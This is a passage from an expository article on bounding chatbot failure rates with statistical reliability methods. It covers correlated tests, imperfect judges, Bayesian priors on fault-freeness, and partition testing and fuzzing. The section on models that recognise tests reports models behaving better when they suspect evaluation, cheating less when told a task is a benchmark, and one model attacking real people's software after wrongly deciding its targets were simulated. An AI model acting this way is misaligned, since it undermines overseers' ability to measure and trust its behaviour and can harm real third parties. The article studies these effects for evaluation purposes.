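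The formula gives the exact variance, but when failures are rare, its bound from a test with no failures is conservative. For example, ρ is also 0.5 if the ten wordings always pass or fail together for half of the requests and are independent for the other half. An exact calculation then gives a bound of about one in 550.

If no prompt fails, the tester can't estimate the correlation ρ, because all the prompts have the same outcome. Counting requests instead of prompts is safer. If no wording of any of the 300 requests fails, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of requests have a failing wording among their ten. The failure rate per prompt can't be higher than the share of requests with a failing wording, so the same bound applies to it whatever the value of ρ.

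Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, argue that a Bayesian assessor doesn't have to assume that tests are independent, and can treat the correlation between them as another unknown. Their model has two parameters, the failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ = x, the tests are independent. If λ = 1, every test gives the same result as the one before it, so the probability of seeing no failures is 1 − x, however many tests are run. A system that fails on one input in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there were ten tests or ten million.

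Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought there was a 5% chance that the tests were positively correlated. For each assessor, they calculated the lowest confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 that was consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As more tests passed, this confidence at first rose almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent, then slowed, peaked and fell towards zero. After enough passes, the most pessimistic explanation consistent with the assessor's beliefs is that the tests were too easy or the judge was broken.

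These are worst cases, so a less pessimistic assessor could reasonably stay confident. Suspecting that the tests were negatively correlated made no visible difference. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results also show much less conflict with the usual calculation if the assessor gives some probability to the program having no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a companion paper, finds that assuming independence sometimes has little or no effect and sometimes has an effect too large to ignore. It also finds that a system with no failures can inspire less confidence than one with some. This is probably because a failure shows that the tests can detect failures.

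Tests can also affect each other through the system's memory. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that counts its own runs and fails when the count exceeds its counter's limit of 65,535. It passes 65,535 tests in a row and fails the next. Reactor protection systems avoid this problem because engineers reset them after each shutdown. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh can avoid it too, but only if the tester counts each whole conversation as one test, because an answer can depend on everything earlier in the conversation. If the chatbot remembers users between conversations, an independent test has to include more than one conversation.

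### A judge that misses failures

Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it recognises a failure when one occurs. Each test then produces a recorded failure with probability s·p, so n tests with no recorded failure show only that s·p is below 3/n. Dividing by s gives

p ≤ 3/(s·n).

For 3,000 tests, a judge with 80% sensitivity raises the bound from one in 1,000 to one in 800, and a judge with 10% sensitivity raises it to one in 100.

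Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection, including failures that other faults mask. The formula shows that an imperfect judge is acceptable if the tester knows s, but s, the fraction of failures the judge detects, is an average over the failures the chatbot produces. A judge that looks only for an ingredient's name misses every answer that describes the ingredient instead, so s is zero for those failures and no number of tests can bound how often they occur.

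A tester can estimate s by mixing known failures into the answers the judge sees. If the judge catches all 59 planted failures, the tester can be 95% confident that s is above 95% for failures like those. Since this estimate and the bound on s·p can each be wrong 5% of the time, the tester should have only 90% confidence in the final bound on p. Testers can't plant kinds of failure they haven't thought of, so people still need to read some of the answers the judge passed.

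The judge can also limit how many tests are possible. Ashmore's team tested a control algorithm that was already in service, using a runnable version of its specification as the judge. They ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, whereas the algorithm alone could run about a million times per second.

### A system that stays the same

A bound applies only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can show that the change doesn't invalidate the earlier data. A chatbot's developer may retrain the model, replace a safety filter or edit the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). Each of these can change which prompts belong to F, even if the product keeps its name.

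For ordinary software, some of the evidence from testing the old version still applies after an update. If the old and new versions give different outputs on at most a share d of inputs, the new failure rate is at most the old one plus d. A tester can estimate d by running both versions on the same random inputs and comparing the outputs automatically. Showing that d is below one in a million still takes three million comparisons without a difference, but nobody has to judge whether the outputs are correct. This doesn't help much with language models, since two versions will word almost every answer differently.

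*Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* starts from evidence that a new system is at least as reliable as the one it replaces. With that evidence, failure-free operation of the old system can support a bound on the new system's probability of failure. Such evidence would be hard to get for a chatbot, because an update can improve most answers and still introduce a new failure mode. Without it, even a billion failure-free conversations with the old model would not support a bound for its replacement.

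### Results that the tester leaves out

A chatbot with a failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 independent tests in a batch. If its developer runs five such batches and reports only the best one, the chance that at least one batch has no failures is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and with 14 batches it is just over half.

The simplest remedy is to report every batch and calculate one bound from the combined results. A developer who still wants to choose the best of five batches can divide the 5% by five and use 99% confidence for each, which raises the batch size from 2,995 tests to 4,603.

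Testing until a long enough streak of passes appears is also misleading. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, a streak of 2,995 passes takes about 19,000 tests on average, which a developer running a million tests a day would complete in less than half an hour.

Repairs cause a similar problem. If the developer trains the chatbot to refuse the prompts that failed and then reruns the same prompts, a clean result shows only that the training worked on those prompts. The developer used them to make the new version, so they are no longer a random sample for testing it, and a new bound requires newly drawn prompts.

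Many testers would also like to watch the results come in and stop when satisfied. The bound still holds if they do this, as long as no test has failed. It drops below the true rate p only after about 3/p tests, and the chance of seeing no failures by then is 5%.

After a failure, the tester can't recalculate the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound after every test and stop at a convenient moment, since each new calculation is another chance to be wrong. The tester needs a confidence sequence, a rule that gives a bound after every test and has at most a 5% chance of ever giving one that is too low. A simple way to make one is to allow a 2.5% chance of error for the bound after no failures, 1.25% for the bound after one, and half the previous allowance for each further failure. The tester then uses the Clopper–Pearson formula with the allowance for the number of failures so far.

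This works because, for each number of failures, the bound first drops below the true rate after a fixed number of tests. The chance of having had so few failures by then is at most the allowance for that number, and the allowances add up to 5%. After 10,000 tests, the bound is 3.7 in 10,000 with no failures and 6.4 in 10,000 with one. With a sample size fixed in advance, the bounds would be 3.0 and 4.7 in 10,000, so being free to stop at any time raises the bound only modestly.

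### A model that recognises tests

Ordinary software can accidentally behave differently under test, as with the GPS jammer. A language model can also recognise that a prompt is probably a test. If it then behaves better than it would in use, the tests will underestimate the failure rate users experience, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

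If a model considers the possibility that it is being tested in 96% of tests, then in the worst case it behaves perfectly in all of those, and only the other 4% show how it behaves in use. Then 3,000 clean tests count as 120, and the bound on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 40. But considering the possibility is different from believing it, and a model that does believe it may still behave as it would in use.

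A narrower measure, which counts only transcripts where awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice, gives a smaller number. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its audits, and that a judge found this effect in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. If the 43% were all worthless as evidence, the bound would rise by a factor of about 1.75. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

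*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how models' behaviour changes when they are told they are being tested. Models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the line used the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. There is little reason to expect Fable 5.2's ratio to hold for rare failures, but if it did, a bound of one in 1,000 from tests that the model recognised would become about one in 200 in use.

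Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in that case, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would also show it.

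Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes. Testers can make tests harder to recognise, but they can't easily confirm that this worked, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Counting failures in real use avoids most of this problem, because it measures how the model behaves with users, whatever the model believes about its situation. But the developer is then relying on failure-free operation, as in Annex D. The count starts again at every update, and a judge has to catch failures among billions of conversations.

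## Adding prior evidence that the system may have no faults

Random tests alone can't support a claim that a program has no faults, but an engineer may have other reasons to believe it. The program may be very short, or someone may have proved mathematically that it does its job. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) made an early formal case for arguing from such evidence instead of from an estimated failure rate.

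Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program perfect if it will never fail in a critical way, however much people use it. They avoid the word "correct" because it usually means agreement with a detailed specification, and the specification may be wrong. In the notation used so far, a perfect program has an empty F. Nobody can be certain that F is empty, so the assessor assigns a probability to it, called the probability of perfection and written here as θ.

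Unlike a failure rate, a claim of perfection still holds when the product is put to a new use with the same range of inputs and the same requirements. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) lists this among the method's advantages.

### What clean tests add to θ

Suppose a system is perfect with probability θ, and otherwise fails on each random test with probability p. A perfect system is certain to pass n tests, and a faulty one passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a system with n clean tests is perfect is

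θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

With θ = 0.9 and n = 3,000, if a faulty system would fail on one input in 1,000, it has a 5% chance of passing every test, so passing them all raises the probability of perfection from 90% to 99.45%. If it would fail on one input in 10,000, the probability rises to 92.4%. At one in ten million, it rises to 90.003%, because a system with such a rare fault is almost certain to pass all 3,000 tests.

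Random tests therefore can't rule out faults much rarer than 1/n. Three million tests without a failure would raise the probability that the system has no faults to 99.45% if the possible fault causes one failure in a million tests, but a fault a thousand times rarer would again leave θ almost unchanged. An assessor who doesn't know p has to allow for the rarest faults and can then claim only the θ they started with, so their confidence that the system has no faults must come mainly from evidence other than the tests.

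The 3,000 clean tests would justify 99.45% only if the assessor knew that any fault in this program would cause a failure at least once in 1,000 inputs. Strigini and Povyakalo trace this idea to work in the 1990s, but object that assessors usually can't rule out a fault that causes failures less often.

### Stating only part of a belief

In practice an assessor doesn't have a single value of p in mind, and few could defend a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior they can justify, and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with that part gives the worst answer.

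Bishop and colleagues developed the method in 2011 after the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 for its main protection software. At one stage, some seemed to reason that, because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, one in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as certain.

Without test results, this reasoning requires very high confidence. If the assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, the worst case is that it equals y with probability 1 − x and equals 1 otherwise. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. To get this chance down to one in 1,000 with a bound y of one in 10,000, the assessor must be 99.91% confident in that bound.

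Clean tests quickly lower the worst-case chance of failure, because a system that always fails can't pass even one. In an example from the same paper, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in 2,000. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is about one in 95 before testing and one in 1,745 after 50 clean tests. More clean tests can never bring it below one in 2,000, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the failure probability is any lower. Assigning some probability to the system having no faults removes this limit.

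Bishop and colleagues also show that, for any particular prior with θ above zero, enough failure-free tests bring the probability of perfection as close to 1 as one likes. But the number of tests needed depends on how rarely a faulty system would fail, so no single number works for every prior.

### The chance of passing as many tests again

The prior is much more useful for predicting a limited period of use. Let u = (1 − p)ⁿ be the chance that a faulty system passes n tests. It passes 2n tests with probability u², so a system that has passed n tests passes n more with probability

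(θ + (1 − θ)u²) / (θ + (1 − θ)u).

This equals 1 when u = 0, because a faulty system would already have failed, and again when u = 1, because a faulty system never fails in practice. In between it dips. Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at u = √θ / (1 + √θ), where the probability is

2√θ / (1 + √θ).

For θ = 0.9 this is 97.4%. The chance is lowest when the failure rate is about 0.72/n, or one in 4,200 when n = 3,000. Uncertainty about p can't lower the chance further, because the average of u² is never less than the square of the average of u.

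Under near-ignorance, a system that had passed n tests had a one in two chance of passing the next n. A θ of only one in nine guarantees the same chance, and θ = 0.5 guarantees 83%. These guarantees hold even though the tests may have added almost nothing to θ, because faults too rare to have shown up in n tests probably won't show up in the next n.

A prior that seems cautious can produce an overly optimistic prediction, and Strigini and Povyakalo call such conservatism deceptive. Suppose the assessor keeps θ = 0.9 but assumes that, if the system is faulty, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This looks pessimistic, since a faulty system would then fail half the time on average. After 3,000 clean tests, however, the predicted chance of any failure in the next 3,000 is about one in 54,000, while the true worst case is one in 38. The prediction is so low because this prior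 gives most of its weight to failure rates that the tests would almost certainly have exposed, so a clean result makes it seem almost certain that the program has no faults.

They also warn that the worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another, so an assessor can't reuse it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found a similar problem with data in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a log records that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a deliberately cautious use of the log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

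### Road tests of self-driving cars

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the ordinary confidence formula, used in an earlier RAND Corporation study, an autonomous car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

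Zhao and colleagues don't require the assessor to believe that the system might be perfect. In their example, the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and θ is the assessor's prior probability that the developer has succeeded. With θ = 0.9, 69 million miles are enough for a 95% probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With θ = 0.1, it takes 476 million miles, far more than the ordinary formula requires.

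The two mileages differ because the assessors start from different odds. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor with θ = 0.9 already has odds of 9 to 1, which only have to roughly double. An assessor with θ = 0.1 starts at 1 to 9, so the odds have to increase by a factor of 171. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only just worse than a human driver, and n clean miles multiply the odds by about e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human rate and ε is the goal. Solving for n gives the two mileages.

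The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from the assessor's strong belief, before any road test, that the car was 100 times safer than required. The assessor can't conclude that the car is better than the goal, however many miles it drives without a failure, because they have expressed no belief about safety levels beyond the goal.

The conservative calculation requires many more miles when accidents have occurred. To show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 fatalities, the ordinary method needs about 5 billion miles, while the conservative one needs 79 billion, even with θ = 0.9.

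Zhao and colleagues also considered updates, which otherwise restart the count of clean miles. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the old version had a 90% chance of meeting a very demanding goal, while the new one has only an 80% chance of being no worse than the old.

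More testing of the old version can't remove that doubt. In a worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves to a new setting and passes 200 scenarios there. Adding 1,000 scenarios passed in the old setting raises the worst-case confidence only from 84% to 90%, where it levels off.

### Extending use step by step

A developer can also claim only enough safety for the next stage of the system's release, rather than for its whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated the θ this requires in the worst case, after a period of operation without an accident.

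| Future operation, compared with past operation | θ needed for a 90% chance of no accident | θ needed for 95% | θ needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| The same amount | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times as much | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times as much | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Over a horizon 100 times longer than the record, the required θ is almost equal to the desired confidence, so the record adds almost nothing. The record helps a lot over shorter horizons, and each accident-free stage of operation justifies a longer next stage.

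The prediction covers less time when the fleet is growing. With θ = 0.92, a fleet of fixed size that has run for a year without an accident has a 95% chance of running another five years without one. If cars join the fleet at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so the fleet drives five times its first-year mileage in about the next year and a half, and the 95% chance covers only that period.

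For a chatbot, the horizon could be very short. Suppose a developer somehow had θ = 0.92 and a million random tests without a failure. That would justify 95% confidence that the next five million queries would produce no failures. At their 2025 rate, ChatGPT's users would send that many in less than three minutes. A full day of use without a failure would extend the horizon to the next five days at the same rate, provided that a judge had reliably checked every answer that day.

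A single failure invalidates the argument, because it reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength. When a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails because of one, people normally withdraw it and investigate.

### Where θ comes from

All these results take θ as given, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can justify it. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, distinguishes two meanings of θ. It could be the share of perfect programs among all those a given development process would produce, or an assessor's confidence in one particular program. The first is a fact about the world that someone could try to measure.

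Littlewood and Rushby think a probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 is credible for a small program with a simple design and a formal proof, but they concede that nobody has experience of assessing such numbers. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that a proof doesn't guarantee that a program is free of faults, because the proof tool may be unsound and the specification may be incomplete or wrong.

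Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using a developer's track record, or the known share of faults that a checking method catches. With either kind of evidence, no one can be sure that a past program had no faults, only that none has appeared so far. So they propose settling for "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure rate so low that it makes no practical difference over the period in question. They admit that the general evidence their method needs isn't widely available.

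Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that aviation certification already relies on θ without naming it. Most of the required checks examine documents and code, so they can't measure a failure rate, but they can make faults less likely. The most critical aircraft software must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for the least critical. The researchers had no measured value of θ, but suggested estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail because of a given kind of flaw, or by counting the approved systems that had never failed that way.

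History also gives reasons for doubt. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recall that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket, and that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. Both projects were expensive and extensively checked.

A small chance that a reliability claim is wrong can account for most of the risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a system with a claimed failure probability of one in a billion. If the claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the true probability could then be as high as one in 1,000, the assessor should plan for about one in 100,000. Claiming an even lower probability wouldn't help, since almost all of the risk comes from that 1% chance. Strigini (2025) recommends preparing a backup claim, a weaker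 limit on the failure probability that other evidence would still support if the main argument failed.

### What could support θ for a language model

A trained language model lacks most of the usual support for a high θ. Its design isn't simple, and Zhao and colleagues note that, despite intense research, nobody can prove that machine-learning software has a correct design. The track record doesn't support a broad claim such as "no prompt gets the recipe" either, because red-teaming regularly misses failures that appear after release. A θ of 0.9 for that claim would be hard to defend, and a value near zero seems more realistic.

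Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini similarly do not expect substantial belief in the perfection of cars on public roads. They are more hopeful about vehicles in mines or factories, if a simple safety monitor can stop the vehicle whenever it approaches an obstacle too fast. Such a monitor needn't use machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods.

Littlewood and Rushby had analysed this arrangement in general. If the complex part fails on a share *a* of demands, and the simple part has a probability *b* of being imperfect, then the chance that both fail on a random demand is at most *ab*. Unlike two ordinary failure rates, these numbers can be multiplied, because whether the simple part is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives. The calculation assumes that an imperfect simple part fails every time the complex one does. If *a* is one in 1,000, *b* is one in 100, and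 one in 100,000 is added for causes that affect both parts, the total is about one in 50,000.

A chatbot's developer could add a small filter that blocks every answer containing a particular string of characters, and might prove that the filter works. Even if an attacker can always defeat the model, so that a = 1, the bound b still holds. The proof would be evidence for an absence claim, but a very narrow one, because the chatbot could still give the recipe in other words. Recognising every wording would probably take another trained model, for which θ is just as hard to justify.

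The training data is another possible source of prior evidence. If the developer removed everything about the gas from it, that is a reason to expect that the model can't give the recipe, whether or not anyone has tried to get it. How high a θ this supports depends on how thorough the removal was and whether the model could work out the recipe from ordinary chemistry.

For a language model, θ would usually be the prior probability of an absence claim with a threshold, such as "no prompt has an elicitation probability above one in a million". If this claim is true, the failure rate is at most one in a million under every distribution of prompts, since an average can't exceed the largest value. The self-driving car calculation therefore applies directly. With θ = 0.9, a 95% probability that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 requires about 83,000 random tests without a failure, compared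 with 300,000 by the ordinary formula. With θ = 0.1, it requires about 570,000.

Bayes' theorem doesn't require the tests to be random. In the formula for θ, (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that a faulty system passes all n random tests. For an attacker's search, this term becomes the chance that the search misses a failure mode that is present (one minus its detection power), which can't be calculated from the number of attempts alone.

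## Tests chosen to find faults in ordinary software

Most software testers pick inputs that seem likely to cause a failure, much as red-teamers do with a chatbot, rather than drawing them at random from the operational profile. Researchers have long argued about whether this finds more faults than random testing, and about what anyone can conclude when it finds none. The argument began with testers who follow fixed rules and later extended to fuzzers, which use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones.

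### One test from each class

In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes whose members should behave alike, and tries at least one input from each class. For a program that takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle, the classes might be equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles. If all the inputs in a class passed or failed together, one test per class would show whether the program was correct. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explain why this is no help in practice. The "equilateral" class may contain a few triangles that the program wrongly calls isosceles, and the tester could not put them in a separate class without already knowing where the program fails.

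Even with imperfect classes, it might be better to spread the tests across them than to ignore them. Suppose there are K classes, all equally common in use, and a share cᵢ of the inputs in class i fail. One test from each class misses every failure with probability

(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − c_K).

If p is the average of the cᵢ, then K tests drawn from the whole input space miss every failure with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The product ∏(1 − cᵢ) can't be larger than this, because the geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never larger than their ordinary mean. Partition testing is therefore at least as likely to find a failure, and its advantage is greatest when all the failures are in one class.

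If inputs are divided into 50 classes and the overall failure rate is one in 100, with every failure in the same class, then half of the inputs in that class fail. Partition testing therefore finds a failure 50% of the time and random testing 39.5% of the time. If the overall failure rate is one in 10,000, both methods succeed about 0.5% of the time. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that random testing is always at least about 63% as effective as partition testing in this simple model.

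Partition testing can do worse than random testing if the classes differ in size. Suppose one class makes up 90% of inputs and a tenth of its inputs fail, while the other class never fails. Testing one input from each class has a 10% chance of finding a failure, but testing two random inputs has a 17% chance, because both usually come from the large class. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the conditions that make partition testing more or less efficient. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, generalised some of their results and worked out when partition testing is as good as random testing even in its worst case.

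In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, using simulated programs that seemed to favour partition testing. According to Hamlet and Taylor, each program had 25 or 50 input classes. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. The two methods still found failures about equally often. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, one per class.

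Hamlet and Taylor suspected that their choice of settings explained this, so they varied the number of classes, the number of tests and how sharply the classes differed. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective. They noticed that the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far more often than any program fit for release. When they made inputs from the failure-prone classes rarer in use, the relative effectiveness of random testing fell to 77% at worst.

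They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage by putting more tests where failures are likely, and that whether the inputs in a class behave alike matters little. They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that the least experienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, or that makes its designer uneasy.

Passing a small number of tests is still weak evidence that a program is reliable. About 4.6 million random tests without a failure give 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses. A hundred tests without a failure, one from each of 100 classes, would show only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses, if partition testing is about as good as random testing. Hamlet and Taylor think no choice of classes, however clever, can make up for that difference. They particularly distrust a release test built from old debugging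 tests. Once programmers have repaired the faults those tests exposed, there is little reason to think passing them means much.

### Which method leaves the better program

These comparisons measure how often a tester finds at least one failure. But a tester could find many trivial failures and miss the one that users encounter every day. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, therefore compared methods by the failure rate that remains after programmers have repaired everything the tests found. They call deliberately looking for failures "debug testing" and sampling randomly from the operational profile "operational testing".

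The Cleanroom development method generally left out debug testing, on the grounds that operational testing finds failures in proportion to their importance. Experienced developers of flight-control software found that idea deeply disturbing.

Frankl and colleagues divide the failing inputs into separate regions, each of which a single repair removes. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the probability that an input in use falls in it, and a detection rate dᵢ, the probability that one debug test falls in it. After n debug tests the region survives with probability (1 − dᵢ)ⁿ, so the average failure rate of the repaired program is

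Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ⁿ.

In operational testing, each region's detection rate equals its failure rate, so the sum becomes Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ. With only one region, debug testing leaves the more reliable program whenever its detection rate d is greater than the region's failure rate q. If a debug test costs ten times as much as an operational test, d has to be about ten times q for debug testing to do better on the same budget.

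When a program has several failure regions, a testing method can find more failures without improving the program more. Suppose one region has a failure rate of one in 100 and five others each have a rate of one in 1,000, for a total of 15 in 1,000. The tester runs six tests and wants to bring the total down to 10 in 1,000, which means removing either the large region or all five small ones. The debug tester divides the inputs into six classes, with one region in each, and tests each class once. The test in the large region's class has a 1% chance of hitting that region. Frankl and colleagues varied the chance of hitting the small ones.

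| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the target | Average failures per 1,000 uses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 9% | 5.8% | 14.4 |
| Debug testing, sure to hit every small region | 100% | 100% | 9.9 |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% | 11.4 |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small region | 97% | 4.1% | 12.4 |
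| Debug testing, sure to hit four small regions, 1% chance for the fifth | 100% | 2.0% | 10.9 |

(The paper prints 1.0 instead of 9.9 in the second row, but 9.9 follows from its assumptions.) A debug tester whose guesses are right half the time almost always finds a failure, yet is less likely to reach the target than someone testing at random. On average, the debug tester still leaves a slightly better program. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that small errors in a tester's intuition can make a large difference.

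Which method does better also depends on the number of tests. In another of their examples, a program has one region with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which the debug tester finds easily, and 19 regions with a failure rate of one in 10,000, which the debug tester hardly ever finds. After 400 tests, the average remaining failure rate is 2.3 in 1,000 with debug testing and 2.5 in 1,000 with operational testing. The two rates are equal after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, the rate is stuck at 1.9 in 1,000 with debug testing but has fallen to 0.7 in 1,000 with operational testing.

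The model assumes that every repair works, that the regions don't overlap and that the judge never misses a failure. It also takes the regions as given, although a real tester doesn't know them. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) extended the comparison to programs of varying quality. According to Frankl and colleagues, preliminary results suggested that a debug tester who does better on average would also have more variable results, and so be more likely to deliver an unacceptably bad program.

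So debug testing can produce the more reliable program, and it may be the only realistic way to improve a program that already fails very rarely. But it can't measure how reliable the program has become, because the share of debug tests that fail estimates the failure rate under the tester's own input distribution, which need not be related to the failure rate in use.

Suppose a program fails on every input in one region and nowhere else. A debug tester's inputs fall in that region once in 100,000 tests, while users' inputs fall in it once in 100. The tester has a 97% chance of running 3,000 tests without a failure, although the program fails on 1% of uses. The density ratio for the region is 1,000, but the tester can't work that out from the clean result. Many human testers also don't draw from a fixed distribution, because they consider the last result when choosing the next input. An operational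 tester avoids both problems by fixing the distribution in advance and matching it to use.

A tester who knew the detection rate d could still use it to work out how strongly a clean result counts against a region of a given kind. The probability that n debug tests find such a region is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is the detection power used in Bayes' theorem. Frankl and colleagues warn against trusting debuggers' own opinion of their abilities, so d would have to be measured, for instance by planting faults.

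### Coverage feedback

A fuzzer can run thousands of tests a second while checking for crashes or other signs of failure. An unguided, or blackbox, fuzzer ignores what happens inside the program. A guided, or greybox, fuzzer uses coverage feedback. Markers added to the program record which pieces of code each run executes. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves that input as a seed and makes later inputs by changing parts of the saved seeds.

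Suppose a program checks the first ten characters of a file one at a time and crashes if they spell "strawberry". Each character has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that fills in all ten at random would need about 10²⁴ tries. Now suppose the program runs a new piece of code after each correct character. A guided fuzzer keeps each input that runs new code. It starts with ten wrong characters, and on each try it changes one random character of the input it kept most recently. It picks the right position one time in ten and the right value one time in 256, so each correct character takes 2,560 tries on average, and the whole word takes about 25,600.

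As with the twelve-digit string, the search is fast only because it can detect partial progress. It couldn't do so if the program compared all ten characters in one operation.

Guided fuzzing has found many faults in real software. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) reports that his group's fuzzers had exposed more than 40 vulnerabilities in large, security-critical programs. Google was then running about ten trillion fuzzing inputs a day on more than 50 open-source projects. But after a week without a crash, an engineer had no way to say how much risk remained, or whether another week of fuzzing would be worthwhile.

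### Testing as the discovery of species

Böhme took his answer from ecology. Ecologists studying insects in a rainforest can't catch them all, so they catch a sample, identify the species and estimate how many species they have missed. For a fuzzer, each input is like an insect, and its species could be the path it takes through the program. Böhme hypothesised that the rare species already found contain information about the ones still missing.

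The main tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces with the story of Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher machine. To estimate the probability that the next test shows something new, count the items seen exactly once and divide by the number of tests:

f₁ / n.

Suppose an unguided fuzzer sends 1,000 files to an image viewer. Of these, 900 take one path, 80 take a second, 12 take a third, and the other eight each take a path that no other file takes. Then f₁ = 8, and the estimated chance that the next file takes a new path is 8 in 1,000.

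To see why this works, let pᵢ be the probability that a file takes path i. The path appears exactly once in n tests with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up over all the paths and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

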